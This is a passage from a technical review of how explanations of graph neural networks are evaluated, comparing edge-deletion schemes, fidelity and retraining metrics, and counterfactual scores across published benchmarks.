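where $E$ is the set of edges, $U$ the set of removed edges, $\psi_{uv}$ the message from $u$ to $v$ and $c_{uv}$ its coefficient. The sum covers only the surviving edges. In the example, this is $(1-\tfrac13)\cdot6=4$, all of it from $c$.

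Removing edges also raises a GCN's coefficients, as in the chain of four nodes, but by less than in the example above because each node's degree includes a self-loop. If $c$ has no other neighbours, its coefficient rises from $1/\sqrt{4\cdot2}\approx0.35$ to $1/\sqrt{2\cdot2}=0.5$.

### When the two agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deleting edges and setting their messages to zero give the same output if every layer meets two conditions. Adding messages of zero must not change the combined message, and deleting edges must not change the coefficients of the remaining edges. Both interventions start from the same node features, so in the first layer the remaining edges carry the same messages with the same coefficients. The zeroed messages add nothing, so every node gets the same vector in the next layer. The same argument applies to each later layer.

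A GIN meets both conditions because it sums over neighbours with a coefficient of 1 for each. A GCN fails the second because its coefficients depend on node degrees. GATv2, a later version of the GAT, also fails the second because its attention weights must add up to one, so they change when a neighbour disappears. GraphSAGE with mean pooling fails the first because the mean of 6, 0 and 0 is 2, not 6.

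To confirm that these failures matter, Di Mauro and colleagues tried every possible set of deletions on a small graph with untrained networks. The largest difference in a class score was 0.41 for GraphSAGE with mean aggregation, 0.61 for the GCN and 0.72 for GATv2. It was zero for the GIN and GraphSAGE with sum aggregation.

The proof also assumes that nodes without edges stay in the graph. If a benchmark removes them, the readout no longer includes their vectors, and even a GIN can produce two different outputs.

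### Testing each ranking under both interventions

An explainer also alters the graph while it searches for an explanation, so the choice between the two interventions applies to the explainer as well as the benchmark. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether an explainer scores better when the benchmark removes edges the same way the explainer did. They used Integrated Gradients, which puts a weight on every edge, raises all the weights together from 0 to 1 and adds up the model's sensitivity to each weight along the way. They ranked the edges of each graph twice. For the structural ranking, they applied the weights before the model computed its degrees or attention, and for the suppression ranking, they applied them to the finished messages.

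They then removed the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of edges in each ranking, once by structural deletion and once by suppression, and measured how far the model's score for its original class fell. The deletion area is the area under the curve that plots this fall against the percentage of edges removed. A larger area means the highest-ranked edges had more effect.

The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets and 22 combinations of a dataset with a GIN, GCN or GATv2. For each combination, they trained networks with 2, 3, 4 and 5 layers from ten random seeds, which makes 40 networks, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. The nine GIN combinations served as controls, and the two interventions agreed on them to within 0.00001, as the proof predicts. Two of the other combinations dropped out because their networks had learned almost nothing, leaving eight with a GCN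 and three with GATv2. Five of these eleven show the range of results:

| Dataset | Network | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the suppression ranking under suppression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
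| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

The sum is the interaction. It is positive when the structural ranking does better, relative to the suppression ranking, under structural deletion than under suppression. The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in 9 of those each ranking also beat the other under its own intervention. The tenth was Synth-Dist, a synthetic task about the distance between two motifs, where the suppression ranking won under both interventions. On BA-2Motifs, the interaction was positive for networks with two layers and negative for deeper ones, a dependence on depth that the average does not show.

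These counts also depend on the measure used and on whether the two directions of an edge are treated together. If the measure is the target class's lead over the other classes instead of its own score, the interaction is positive in 9 combinations, and each ranking wins under its own intervention in 8. The main experiment treated the two directions of each edge as separate items, so it could remove a bond in one direction only. When Di Mauro and colleagues ranked and removed both directions together, which is closer to what a chemist would mean by deleting a bond, all 11 combinations showed both effects.

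#### A weaker result for GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer's mask can also act before or after normalisation. Di Mauro and colleagues trained both versions on the same 11 combinations, and each version had the larger deletion area under its own intervention in only 4. In four others, including BA-2Motifs with a GCN, the structural mask had the larger deletion area under both interventions. On BA-MultiShapes, each mask did better under the other's intervention. The matching effect found with Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't carry over consistently to GNNExplainer. Restarts of GNNExplainer also often gave different results, and Di Mauro and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

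A simpler comparison scored a single GNNExplainer ranking under both interventions, so its result doesn't depend on how the two masks differ. In 7 of the 11 combinations, the scores differed by more than the uncertainty. Suppression gave the higher score in 5 of these and structural deletion in 2, so no fixed correction could convert one score into the other.

Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either intervention is right or that a larger deletion area means a better explanation. Structural deletion can produce impossible molecules, and suppression can produce internal values that never occurred in training. They tested only graph classification, and all three GATv2 datasets consist of molecules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of the domain. They chose the main measure after discarding an earlier run but before reading the results reported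 here.

### Which intervention an explainer uses

Two implementations of the same explainer can remove an edge in different ways. In the original formula for GNNExplainer, the mask multiplies the adjacency matrix, and a GCN that computes its degrees from the masked matrix performs a soft structural deletion. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, the mask multiplies the messages after normalisation, which is suppression. Kosan and colleagues took their GNNExplainer code from a different repository, so results for the PyTorch Geometric version may not apply to GNNX-BENCH. For other methods that weight edges, such as PGExplainer, RCExplainer and CF², one has to check where the code applies the weights.

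CF-GNNExplainer recomputes a GCN's degrees after each deletion, so its search uses structural deletion. SubgraphX instead sets the features of absent nodes to zero but keeps their edges, so the degrees stay the same. From the second layer on, however, an absent node can pass on what it has received from its neighbours.

A benchmark that scores every method by structural deletion would therefore test CF-GNNExplainer under the same intervention it uses in its search, but test the library's version of GNNExplainer under a different one. This could favour counterfactual explainers over factual ones when both are used as lists of deletions. That is an inference from the results for Integrated Gradients, since Di Mauro and colleagues tested no counterfactual explainer. Their GNNExplainer results suggest that the advantage may be small or absent.

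Structural deletion is still the natural choice for counterfactual explanations, because a user who asks what the model would predict for an edited molecule has to give it that molecule, and suppression doesn't correspond to any molecule. The choice is less clear for factual explanations, and Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting results under both interventions when the question being asked doesn't determine which one to use.

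### Graphs unlike the training data

Deleting part of a graph also causes distribution shift. A base model learns from whole molecules, but a sufficiency test may give it only a nitro group. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that high accuracy on ordinary graphs is weak evidence of accuracy on such fragments, which may never occur in the data. A correct explanation can then fail the test because the model handles small graphs badly. Removing irrelevant edges can also change the prediction because the remaining graph is unusual.

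In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) plotted the vectors that a GIN computes for explanations of one mutagenic molecule. The explanations were valid mutagenic fragments, but their vectors were closer to those of non-mutagenic molecules than to those of mutagenic ones. On BA-2Motifs, random explanations had the best sufficiency of all the methods compared. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the exact inverse of the reference explanation scored best.

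References can be wrong about a model, so these results alone don't prove that the scores are flawed. Amara and colleagues ran a stronger test on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids. These motifs make up about 6.5% of the edges. When the researchers deleted the other edges first, the model's accuracy fell even though the motifs were still intact.

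The prediction for a damaged graph still shows how the base model behaves on that graph, but it is hard to use to explain the prediction for the intact graph. The prediction may change because particular edges are missing or because the resulting graph is unusual overall. The three repairs below are meant to separate these causes.

### GInX-Eval: training the model on damaged graphs

GInX-Eval makes damaged graphs familiar to the model by training on them:

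1. Run the explainer on all training and test graphs and rank each graph's edges.
2. Delete the top 10% of edges from every graph.
3. Continue training the base model on the damaged training graphs (fine-tuning).
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test graphs. The GInX score is one minus this accuracy.
5. Repeat with larger shares of the edges, starting from the intact graphs each time.

A high score means the deleted edges contained information the model couldn't recover from the rest. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to accuracy losses that come early in the ranking.

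Amara and colleagues tested the procedure on BA-HouseGrid with three artificial explainers: a reference ranking of the edges, a random ranking, and the inverse of the reference. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply once they had deleted the 10% of edges that the reference ranked highest. It began to fall after 20% with the random ranking, and it did not fall with the inverse. Without fine-tuning, it fell for all three.

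On every dataset except Benzene, the results are less convincing because deleting random edges reduced accuracy about as much as deleting the edges in the reference explanation. Amara and colleagues suggest that random deletions hit a few of the important edges, and that losing a few is enough to reduce accuracy. But if a correct explanation scores no better than a random one, an explainer that fails to beat random may still be correct. This weakens their conclusion that Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer, RCExplainer and others are no better than random. That conclusion would contradict GNNX-BENCH, which recommends RCExplainer. Amara and colleagues also say elsewhere in their paper that PGExplainer and RCExplainer perform well on the GInX score.

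Retraining also has a flaw that researchers first noticed with images. The pattern of deletions can reveal the class, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) call information leakage in *F-Fidelity*. Suppose an explainer always marks a bond in a ring when the model predicts "mutagenic" and a bond in a chain when it doesn't. Once the marked bonds are deleted, the retrained network can infer the class from which bond is missing. Its accuracy stays high, so the deleted bonds look unimportant even if the original model relied on them. Zheng and colleagues direct this criticism at ROAR, the image method on which GInX-Eval builds, but it could also apply to GInX-Eval, which likewise retrains on deletions that the explainer chose.

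The effect also depends on how edges are removed. Amara and colleagues tried "soft" removal, which keeps an edge but sets its weight to zero. Accuracy fell by a few hundredths or less on most datasets, compared with tenths when edges were actually deleted. They attribute this to the way their networks use edge weights. Their GIN variant adds a transformed weight to the neighbour's vector, so the vector still gets through when the weight is zero. Soft removal of this kind is therefore neither structural deletion nor suppression.

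Computing time is a smaller problem. Fine-tuning the GIN once on the mutagenicity data took 67 seconds, so fine-tuning it at ten levels of deletion with five seeds each takes almost an hour per explainer. Amara and colleagues recommend the procedure for checking other scores, not for routine use.

### Robust Fidelity: removing only a little

Zheng and colleagues rule out retraining because users often can't retrain the model they want to explain. They propose Robust Fidelity instead, which measures how much the model's output changes when edges are deleted at random, inside the explanation for the RFid+ score and outside it for RFid−. They delete each edge with a probability of only 0.1 to keep the graphs close to the original, and they average the change over 50 repetitions. With a probability of 1, the scores become the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−.

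To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues altered the reference explanations by removing 0% to 90% of the correct edges and adding 0% to 90% of the other edges. They calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of edges by which an explanation differed from the reference. A perfect necessity score would have a correlation of −1, and a perfect sufficiency score would have a correlation of 1.

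| Base model | Dataset | Fid+ | RFid+ | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
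| GIN | MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The improvement is large in most rows, but with the GIN on Tree-Grid, the old and new scores all rank the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalises poorly on this dataset. Alternatively, the GIN may not rely on the grid, in which case the reference is wrong for this model and the scores may be right. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities because it treats the reference as correct throughout.

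The correlations in the table also test only whether the scores respond to missing edges. Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation with the share of added edges held fixed and then averaged the results, so the correlations do not show whether the scores respond to superfluous edges. They acknowledge that their scores ignore the size of the explanation, and Azzolin and colleagues confirmed this weakness for RFid+.

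If an explanation has only two edges and each is removed with a probability of 0.1, both survive 81% of the time. In most repetitions the model therefore receives the intact graph, which avoids distribution shift but reveals nothing about the explanation. Zheng and colleagues note in the *F-Fidelity* paper that large explanations have the opposite problem, because removing a fixed share of their edges can still delete many. They add that some models are unreliable even after small changes.

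### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on random deletions

F-Fidelity combines the two approaches. It first fine-tunes a copy of the base model on inputs from which it has removed random parts, up to a share $\beta$ of each input. The explainer has no influence on these removals, so they can't reveal its choices, and one fine-tuned copy serves for all explainers. F-Fidelity then scores explanations on this copy by partial removal, as in Robust Fidelity, but never removes more than the share $\beta$. For an explanation with $s$ elements in an input with $N$ elements, the share of the explanation it removes is

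$$\alpha^+=\min\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta N}{s}\right)$$

For example, if a graph has 30 edges, its explanation has 10, and $\beta=0.1$, removing half the explanation would mean removing five edges, but the limit is three.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by making an explainer worse in controlled steps, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did. The researchers also proved that, for a faithful explainer, the score stays constant over certain ranges of explanation size, and that the number of elements that matter can be inferred from the lengths of these ranges. Their experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs.

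The limit could cause trouble on graphs because it depends on input size, so the number of deleted edges can vary from graph to graph. Azzolin and colleagues warn against this variation for necessity scores. Images scaled to the same size don't have this problem.

GInX-Eval and F-Fidelity also score an explanation on a different model from the one it explains. Fine-tuning on damaged graphs rewards a network for using whatever evidence remains, so a model that relied on one nitro group may learn to use other parts of the molecule too. F-Fidelity at least uses the same altered model for every explainer. Of the three methods, only Robust Fidelity leaves the base model unchanged.

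### Retraining on explanations and on what is left

GNNX-BENCH also uses retraining, though not as a repair for distribution shift. Kosan and colleagues train one new network on the explanation subgraphs alone and another on the residual graphs, both with the true labels. They divide the test accuracy of each by that of the original model:

$$\text{Reproducibility}^+=\frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi_S)}{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi)},\qquad\text{Reproducibility}^-=\frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi_R)}{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi)}$$

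Here $\Phi$ is the original model, $\Phi_S$ is the network trained on explanations, and $\Phi_R$ is the network trained on residual graphs. If the explanations contained everything needed to predict the labels and the residual graphs contained nothing useful, the first ratio would be about 1 and the second would fall to the level expected from guessing.

Kosan and colleagues tested seven factual explainers on six datasets, with explanations of 1 to 10 edges. They trained networks on the explanations and, separately, on the residual graphs, which lack the edges that the explainers ranked highest. Networks trained on explanations generally became more accurate as the explanations grew but often fell short of the original accuracy. Networks trained on residual graphs stayed close to the original accuracy. Kosan and colleagues conclude that the explainers "hardly capture the real cause of the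 GNN predictions".

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the second ratio depends on a network that learned from different data. Suppose mutagenic molecules in a dataset always contain both a nitro group and a second distinctive group, and harmless molecules contain neither. The base model uses only the nitro group, and the explainer correctly returns it. A new network trained on the residual graphs can learn to use the second group and reach full accuracy. Reproducibility⁻ is then 1 because the data contain the same information twice, even though the explanation of the original model is perfect.

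GInX-Eval provides evidence that such redundancy is common. When Amara and colleagues randomly deleted half the edges of their mutagenicity molecules and fine-tuned the model, it still reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 91% on intact molecules. That would be a ratio of about 0.94 without any explainer. The GNNX-BENCH explanations have at most 10 edges, a third of the edges in an average Mutagenicity molecule, so we should expect high ratios there whatever the explainer does. Comparing these ratios with those for random edges would show how much the explainers contribute.

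Deleting bonds also leaves the atoms in place unless the benchmark removes them separately, so a network can still detect that a molecule contains nitrogen and oxygen. Even a useless network that always predicts "inactive" would have a ratio of 0.80 on the AIDS dataset.

The ratio for explanations alone has similar problems. It may be below 1 because ten edges are too few to determine the true label, even if they are enough to preserve the original model's prediction. It can also be too high if the choice of edges reveals the class, which is also a criticism of ROAR. For SubgraphX on Mutagenicity, single-edge explanations have a ratio of 1.11, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 97%, compared with 87% for the original model.

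Kosan and colleagues call the SubgraphX figures unreliable because they had explanations only for the test graphs, which they had to split again for training and testing. On MUTAG, the ratio falls from 1.08 with four edges to 0.11 with five. All the MUTAG averages and spreads for SubgraphX are consistent with ten runs that each had a single test molecule, which the network classified either correctly or incorrectly.

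Elsewhere in the paper, Kosan and colleagues say more cautiously that explainers capture specific signals learned by the model, not all the signals in the data. By their own definition, a factual explanation doesn't need to do more than that.

Some users want to know about the data, such as chemists looking for the cause of toxicity. The Explanation-Generalization Score of Zhang and colleagues is for this purpose. They train a new network with a penalty for relying on nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs with different properties, such as heavier molecules. The score is the gain in accuracy over a network trained without the penalty. If a base model relies on a misleading cue and an explainer correctly identifies it, the new network will probably do badly on the new graphs, so the explainer will get a low score even though its explanation is accurate.

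## Scoring counterfactual edits

A single counterfactual explanation is easy to check. One runs the base model on the edited graph and sees whether the prediction has changed. Comparing explainers is harder, because they succeed on different graphs, need different numbers of edits and may return one candidate per graph or many. GNNX-BENCH and the 2026 comparative study by Villia and colleagues both report validity (the share of inputs whose prediction changes) and size (the number of edits). The comparative study adds three more scores:

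- The probability drop is the fall in the base model's probability for its original prediction, $P(\hat y\mid\mathcal{G})-P(\hat y\mid\mathcal{G}^*)$. Villia and colleagues call it fidelity.
- Minimality is the share of subsets of the edits that leave the prediction unchanged when one makes only those edits. It is meant to detect redundant edits.
- Motif proximity is the share of edits that touch at least one node of the motif in a synthetic dataset.

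"Minimal" can also just mean small. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on CF-GNNExplainer, calls that method's counterfactuals minimal because they delete few edges, both in number and as a share of the neighbourhood.

### Small edits, but many failures

The table below shows Kosan and colleagues' results for graph classification with a GCN. Their "sufficiency" is converted to validity, and the average number of edits is in brackets.

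| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² ($\alpha=0$) | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 60% (1.1) | 10% (1.0) | 45% (17.2) |
| Mutagenicity | 60% (1.0) | 50% (2.8) | out of memory |
| AIDS | 9% (1.0) | 2% (5.3) | 16% (164.9) |
| Proteins | 4% (1.0) | 0% | out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 28% (1.0) | 19% (8.6) | 4% (218.6) |
| ogbg-molhiv | 10% (1.0) | 4% (10.5) | out of memory |

RCExplainer's successes nearly always take only one deletion, but on most datasets it fails more often than it succeeds. CLEAR has the highest validity on AIDS, with about 165 edits per molecule. An average AIDS molecule has 16 atoms and therefore only 120 pairs of atoms, too few for 165 different edge edits. CLEAR may have succeeded mainly on unusually large molecules, or the count may include each edge twice. The figure for IMDB-B is also too high for an average graph, which has about 190 pairs of nodes.

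Kosan and colleagues also report sparsity, the share of the original edges that remain in the counterfactual. Additions don't affect this score. CLEAR keeps 66% of the edges on AIDS, so most of its 165 edits must be additions. On large graphs, sparsity can also be nearly the same for edits of different sizes. On BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer and CF² both keep 99% of the edges around a node, although CF² deletes three times as many. For CF² on AIDS, the reported sparsity and size are inconsistent, because deleting five edges and keeping 99% would require a molecule with several hundred bonds.

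### Averaging over successes only

The comparative study, like GNNX-BENCH, averages size over successes only, so an explainer that also solves harder graphs can look worse. Suppose method A solves three of ten graphs with one edit each. Method B solves the same three with one edit each, and five more with six edits each. B's average size is

$$\frac{3\cdot1+5\cdot6}{8}=4.125$$

against 1 for A, although B does at least as well on every graph.

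Reporting the share of all inputs solved within each edit budget avoids this problem, as it would for factual rankings used as deletion lists. A and B both score 30% for budgets of one to five edits, and B scores 80% for budgets of six or more. One can also compare edit sizes on the graphs that both methods solve, where A and B both average one edit. But that comparison omits B's five extra successes, and in practice the methods may have very few solved graphs in common. CF² succeeded on about 2% of the 200 AIDS test molecules, so it shares at most about four successes with RCExplainer.

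The published averages are sometimes enough to compare two methods at every budget. Every success takes at least one edit, so if the average size is $s$, at least a fraction $2-s$ of the successes took exactly one. On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer averages 1.01 edits, so it changes at least 59% of the predictions with a single deletion. CF² changes 50% with any number of edits, so RCExplainer is ahead at every budget. By the same reasoning, RCExplainer is ahead of CF² on the other five datasets. On AIDS, RCExplainer is presumably ahead of CLEAR at small budgets and behind it at very large ones, but the averages don't show at what budget CLEAR overtakes it.

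### Which way the prediction changes

Validity also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. In the paper that introduced DR-CFGNN, Villia and colleagues tested a set of molecules in which the mutagenic ones contain a benzene ring with a nitro group and the others do not. Deleting one edge changed the prediction for every mutagenic molecule. They didn't try to change predictions from non-mutagenic to mutagenic, because creating the group would generally require new atoms. If 60 of 100 test molecules were mutagenic, an explainer that only deletes edges could change the prediction for all 60 but none of the other 40, giving a validity of 60%.

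Tree-Cycles probably has such a ceiling too. Its 871 nodes are consistent with a 511-node tree plus 60 six-node rings, which would put 41% of the nodes in rings. Deleting edges can't create a ring, so CF-GNNExplainer's validity of 39% in the comparative study may be close to the most that deletion can achieve.

Explainers that add edges can also make some class changes more easily than others. When Villia and colleagues set a target class for DR-CFGNN on BA-3Motifs, it reached the "house" class for over 90% of the graphs but the "ring" class for only about a third. They had limited it to two deletions and five additions, which makes it hard to turn a densely connected motif into a sparse one. A benchmark should therefore report validity separately for each original class and, if there are more than two classes, for each target class.

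### The dispute over α

For node classification, Kosan and colleagues compared CF-GNNExplainer with CF². Accuracy is the share of deleted edges that belong to the motif. The last column is an estimate of F1 from their averages, under the assumption that the motif has 6 edges in Tree-Cycles and BA-Shapes and 12 in Tree-Grid.

| Dataset | Method | Validity | Edits | Accuracy | Estimated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
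| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 50% | 1.03 | 100% | 0.29 |
| Tree-Cycles | CF² | 24% | 4.55 | 75% | 0.64 |
| Tree-Grid | CF-GNNExplainer | 91% | 1.42 | 93% | 0.20 |
| Tree-Grid | CF² | 1% | 7.00 | 14% | 0.11 |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 63% | 1.37 | 92% | 0.34 |
| BA-Shapes | CF² | 75% | 4.24 | 69% | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues found that CF² was the better method with $\alpha=0.6$. Kosan and colleagues attribute its weaker results at $\alpha=0$ to the penalty for large explanations.

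A dominant size penalty could explain CF²'s failures, since a strong enough penalty makes deleting nothing the best option. But CF² should then return very small edits when it returns any, and it deletes four to seven edges where CF-GNNExplainer usually needs one or two. Its edits may be larger partly because its loss rewards deletions until another class leads by a clear margin, while CF-GNNExplainer's loss stops rewarding them once the prediction changes.

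The two papers' results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the papers used different scores. Tan and colleagues measured sufficiency, necessity and agreement with the reference explanation, rather than validity and size. Deleting a single correct edge gives perfect accuracy but misses the other five edges in a six-edge ring, so F1 is low. In the table's estimates, CF² has the higher F1, even with $\alpha=0$, on Tree-Cycles and BA-Shapes, the two of these datasets that Tan and colleagues tested. The estimates are rough because they multiply averages and cover only successes, but the gaps are wide.

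In their comparative study, Villia and colleagues ran CF² on nodes with $\alpha=0.6$. CF-GNNExplainer still had higher validity and fewer edits on both datasets that the study shares with GNNX-BENCH, so the choice of score probably explains more of the reversal than $\alpha$ does. Settling the matter would require varying $\alpha$ and the size penalty on one base model and reporting both kinds of score.

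On BA-Shapes, where CF² has the higher validity, CF-GNNExplainer changes at least 40% of the predictions with a single deletion, so it may well be ahead at small budgets and CF² at larger ones. The uncertainty of the CF² result is unclear because the paper's standard deviation of 0.88 must be a misprint, as shares between 0 and 1 can't vary that much.

### Brute force as a baseline

The comparative study covers six published explainers on eleven datasets, seven for graph classification and four for node classification. One explainer, GCFExplainer, uses random walks to look for counterfactuals that apply to many input graphs at once. For graph classification, Villia and colleagues also run their brute-force search, which allows at most two deletions and two additions. The table again gives validity, with the average number of edits in brackets.

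| Dataset | Brute force | GCFExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100% (1.0) | 100% (4.3) | 79% (5.1) | 88% (36.7) | 96% (8.5) | 57% (29.6) |
| BA-2Motifs, 3 classes | 100% (1.0) | 100% (1.4) | 49% (1.8) | 100% (1.0) | 100% (8.4) | 73% (29.9) |
| BA-3Motifs | 100% (1.3) | 100% (1.0) | 68% (12.9) | 100% (8.4) | 76% (8.4) | 70% (31.4) |
| BA-4Motifs | 100% (1.2) | 100% (1.0) | 61% (6.8) | 100% (5.8) | 100% (4.3) | 79% (31.1) |
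| BBBP | 65% (1.6) | 100% (16.8) | 22% (2.1) | 90% (10.5) | 34% (4.7) | 38% (28.0) |
| Graph-Twitter | 44% (1.4) | 100% (18.3) | 1% (1.6) | 82% (8.2) | 38% (7.9) | 79% (32.4) |
| Graph-SST5 | 54% (1.4) | 100% (17.2) | 6% (2.2) | 86% (9.0) | 45% (8.7) | 80% (25.7) |

On BA-2Motifs, one edit is enough to change the model's prediction for every graph. D4Explainer uses 37 edits on average, more than the number of edges in the graph, and still fails on 12% of the graphs. Depending on the version, DR-CFGNN reaches 87% to 93% validity with about 1.4 edits, but Villia and colleagues chose its limits knowing that one or two edits turn one motif into the other.

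Comparison with the baseline also shows that a small average number of edits can be misleading. CF² averages 1.6 edits on Graph-Twitter but solved about 1% of the 692 test graphs. The brute-force search solved 44%, with slightly fewer edits. Villia and colleagues attribute the search's lower validity on real data to timeouts. Graphs it left unsolved may still have a counterfactual with four edits or fewer, so its validity is only a lower bound on what a perfect search could achieve with the same edits.

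The brute-force search also doesn't always find the smallest edit. On BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs, GCFExplainer succeeds on every graph with an average of one edit, while the brute-force search averages 1.27 and 1.24. Unless GCFExplainer made other changes that the count leaves out, a single edit would have been enough for every graph. The brute-force search may have tried pairs of additions before it tried single deletions.

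#### Easy and hard predictions

The probability drop can indicate which predictions an explainer changed. On BBBP, RSGG-CE has an average drop of 0.12. With two classes, the original class ends up with a probability of at most 0.5, so its average probability before the edits was at most 0.62. RSGG-CE therefore succeeded mostly where the base model was already unsure. D4Explainer's average drop of 0.85 means it also changed confident predictions. But a larger drop isn't always better, because a user who wants the smallest change doesn't need the model to be confident about the new class.

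### The best of several counterfactuals

In Villia and colleagues' study, CF², RSGG-CE and GIST return one counterfactual per graph, but D4Explainer draws 150 candidates. When a method finds several counterfactuals, they measure size, probability drop and motif proximity on the one that is best by the method's own criterion. They also report the size of the first counterfactual found. For D4Explainer on BA-2Motifs, this is 51 edits, compared with 37 for the best one. For GCFExplainer on BA-4Motifs, it is 30, compared with 1.

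Choosing the best of many attempts can make a poor search method look good. If a method's counterfactuals had sizes spread evenly from 1 to 50, one attempt would average 25.5 edits, while the smallest of 150 independent attempts would average about 1.05. A user who has time for 150 attempts does benefit from this, but could also run a faster method many times with different seeds. A fair table would use the same number of attempts for every method or show how size falls as the number of attempts grows.

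The study reports size for a graph's best counterfactual but averages minimality over all of the graph's counterfactuals, so the two scores for one method can describe different edits. On BA-4Motifs, for example, GCFExplainer's best counterfactuals have only one edit and so can't contain a redundant edit, but its minimality is 0.5.

### What the minimality score measures

The minimality score depends on which subsets of the edits are counted. The formula in Villia and colleagues' DR-CFGNN paper counts every non-empty subset, including the full set, which always changes the prediction. The table compares this rule with two alternatives by giving the score each assigns to a perfect counterfactual, one that changes the prediction only when all its edits are present.

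| Subsets counted | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| all except the empty set (the printed formula) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| all | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| all except the full set | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The published results don't follow the printed formula. For graph classification, the brute-force search makes one edit per graph on BA-2Motifs and has a minimality of 1, which fits the rule that leaves out the full set of edits. For node classification, CF-GNNExplainer deletes exactly one edge per success on Tree-Cycles and has a minimality of 0.5, which fits the rule that counts every subset. Under that rule, D4Explainer could reach at most 0.58 on Tree-Cycles with its average of 1.33 edits, but the study reports 0.904. The node results may therefore mix two ways of counting, so they shouldn't be compared with the graph results.

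Even with a fixed rule, the score doesn't measure redundancy well. Suppose the score counts all subsets of ten edits, of which one changes the prediction by itself and nine do nothing. Half of the subsets contain the decisive edit, so the score is 0.5, the same as it would be without the nine useless edits. If the prediction changes only when $j$ particular edits are all present, the score is $1-2^{-j}$, however many useless edits come with them. If any one of $m$ edits is enough to change the prediction, the score is $2^{-m}$. The score thus depends mainly on how the effective edits work together.

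Leaving out the full set helps only with short explanations. A single decisive edit scores 1 alone, 0.67 with one useless edit and 0.57 with two, but the score never falls below 0.5, no matter how many useless edits one adds. Useless edits may explain GCFExplainer's scores of 0.5 on three synthetic datasets, since its first counterfactuals there have about 30 edits and a single edit is often enough to change the prediction.

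A perfect minimality score doesn't guarantee the smallest counterfactual. If two additions change the prediction only when made together, neither is redundant, but a single deletion elsewhere might also change the prediction. This is probably why the brute-force search has a minimality of 1 on BA-3Motifs even though it returns unnecessary pairs of edits. Computing the score exactly is also impractical for large sets of edits, because a set of 37 has about 137 billion subsets.

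A simpler test would be to undo edits one at a time for as long as the prediction stays changed. If a benchmark did this for every method and reported the number of edits before and after, the difference would be the number of redundant edits. For a method that returned ten edits where one was enough, the benchmark would report nine redundant edits instead of a score of 0.5.

### Edits near the motif

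Villia and colleagues find that CF² usually makes the edits closest to the motif, while RSGG-CE and GIST rarely do. On BA-2Motifs, the average motif proximity is 0.59 for CF², 0.45 for GCFExplainer, 0.44 for D4Explainer, 0.32 for RSGG-CE and 0.27 for GIST. They don't report a score for random edits, but it is easy to calculate.

A BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes, five of them in the motif. Of its 300 pairs of nodes, 110 include at least one motif node, so a pair chosen at random touches the motif 37% of the time. A random deletion touches it about 25% of the time, because only six or seven of the 25 or 26 edges touch the motif. RSGG-CE and GIST, which add and delete edges, therefore do no better than random edits. CF² only deletes edges, so its chance level is about 25%, and it beats that by a wider margin than one would guess from the raw scores.

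An explainer can have low proximity and still describe its model correctly. Villia and colleagues assume that changing the prediction on these datasets requires changing the motif, but their brute-force search contradicts this. On BA-2Motifs, the search makes one edit per graph and has a proximity of 0.60, so for 40% of the graphs it changes the prediction without changing the motif. On the three-class version, it does so for 76%. The base models evidently respond to edges outside the motif, as a model that counts edges would, so an explainer that reports such an edge is correct about its model.

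### The same method with different figures

GNNX-BENCH and the comparative study have no graph-classification dataset in common. They overlap on two node-classification datasets and two methods:

| Dataset | Method | Kosan and colleagues | Villia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 63% (1.4) | 100% (1.1) |
| BA-Shapes | CF² | 75% (4.2) | 69% (22.9) |
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 50% (1.0) | 39% (1.0) |
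| Tree-Cycles | CF² | 24% (4.6) | 35% (4.7) |

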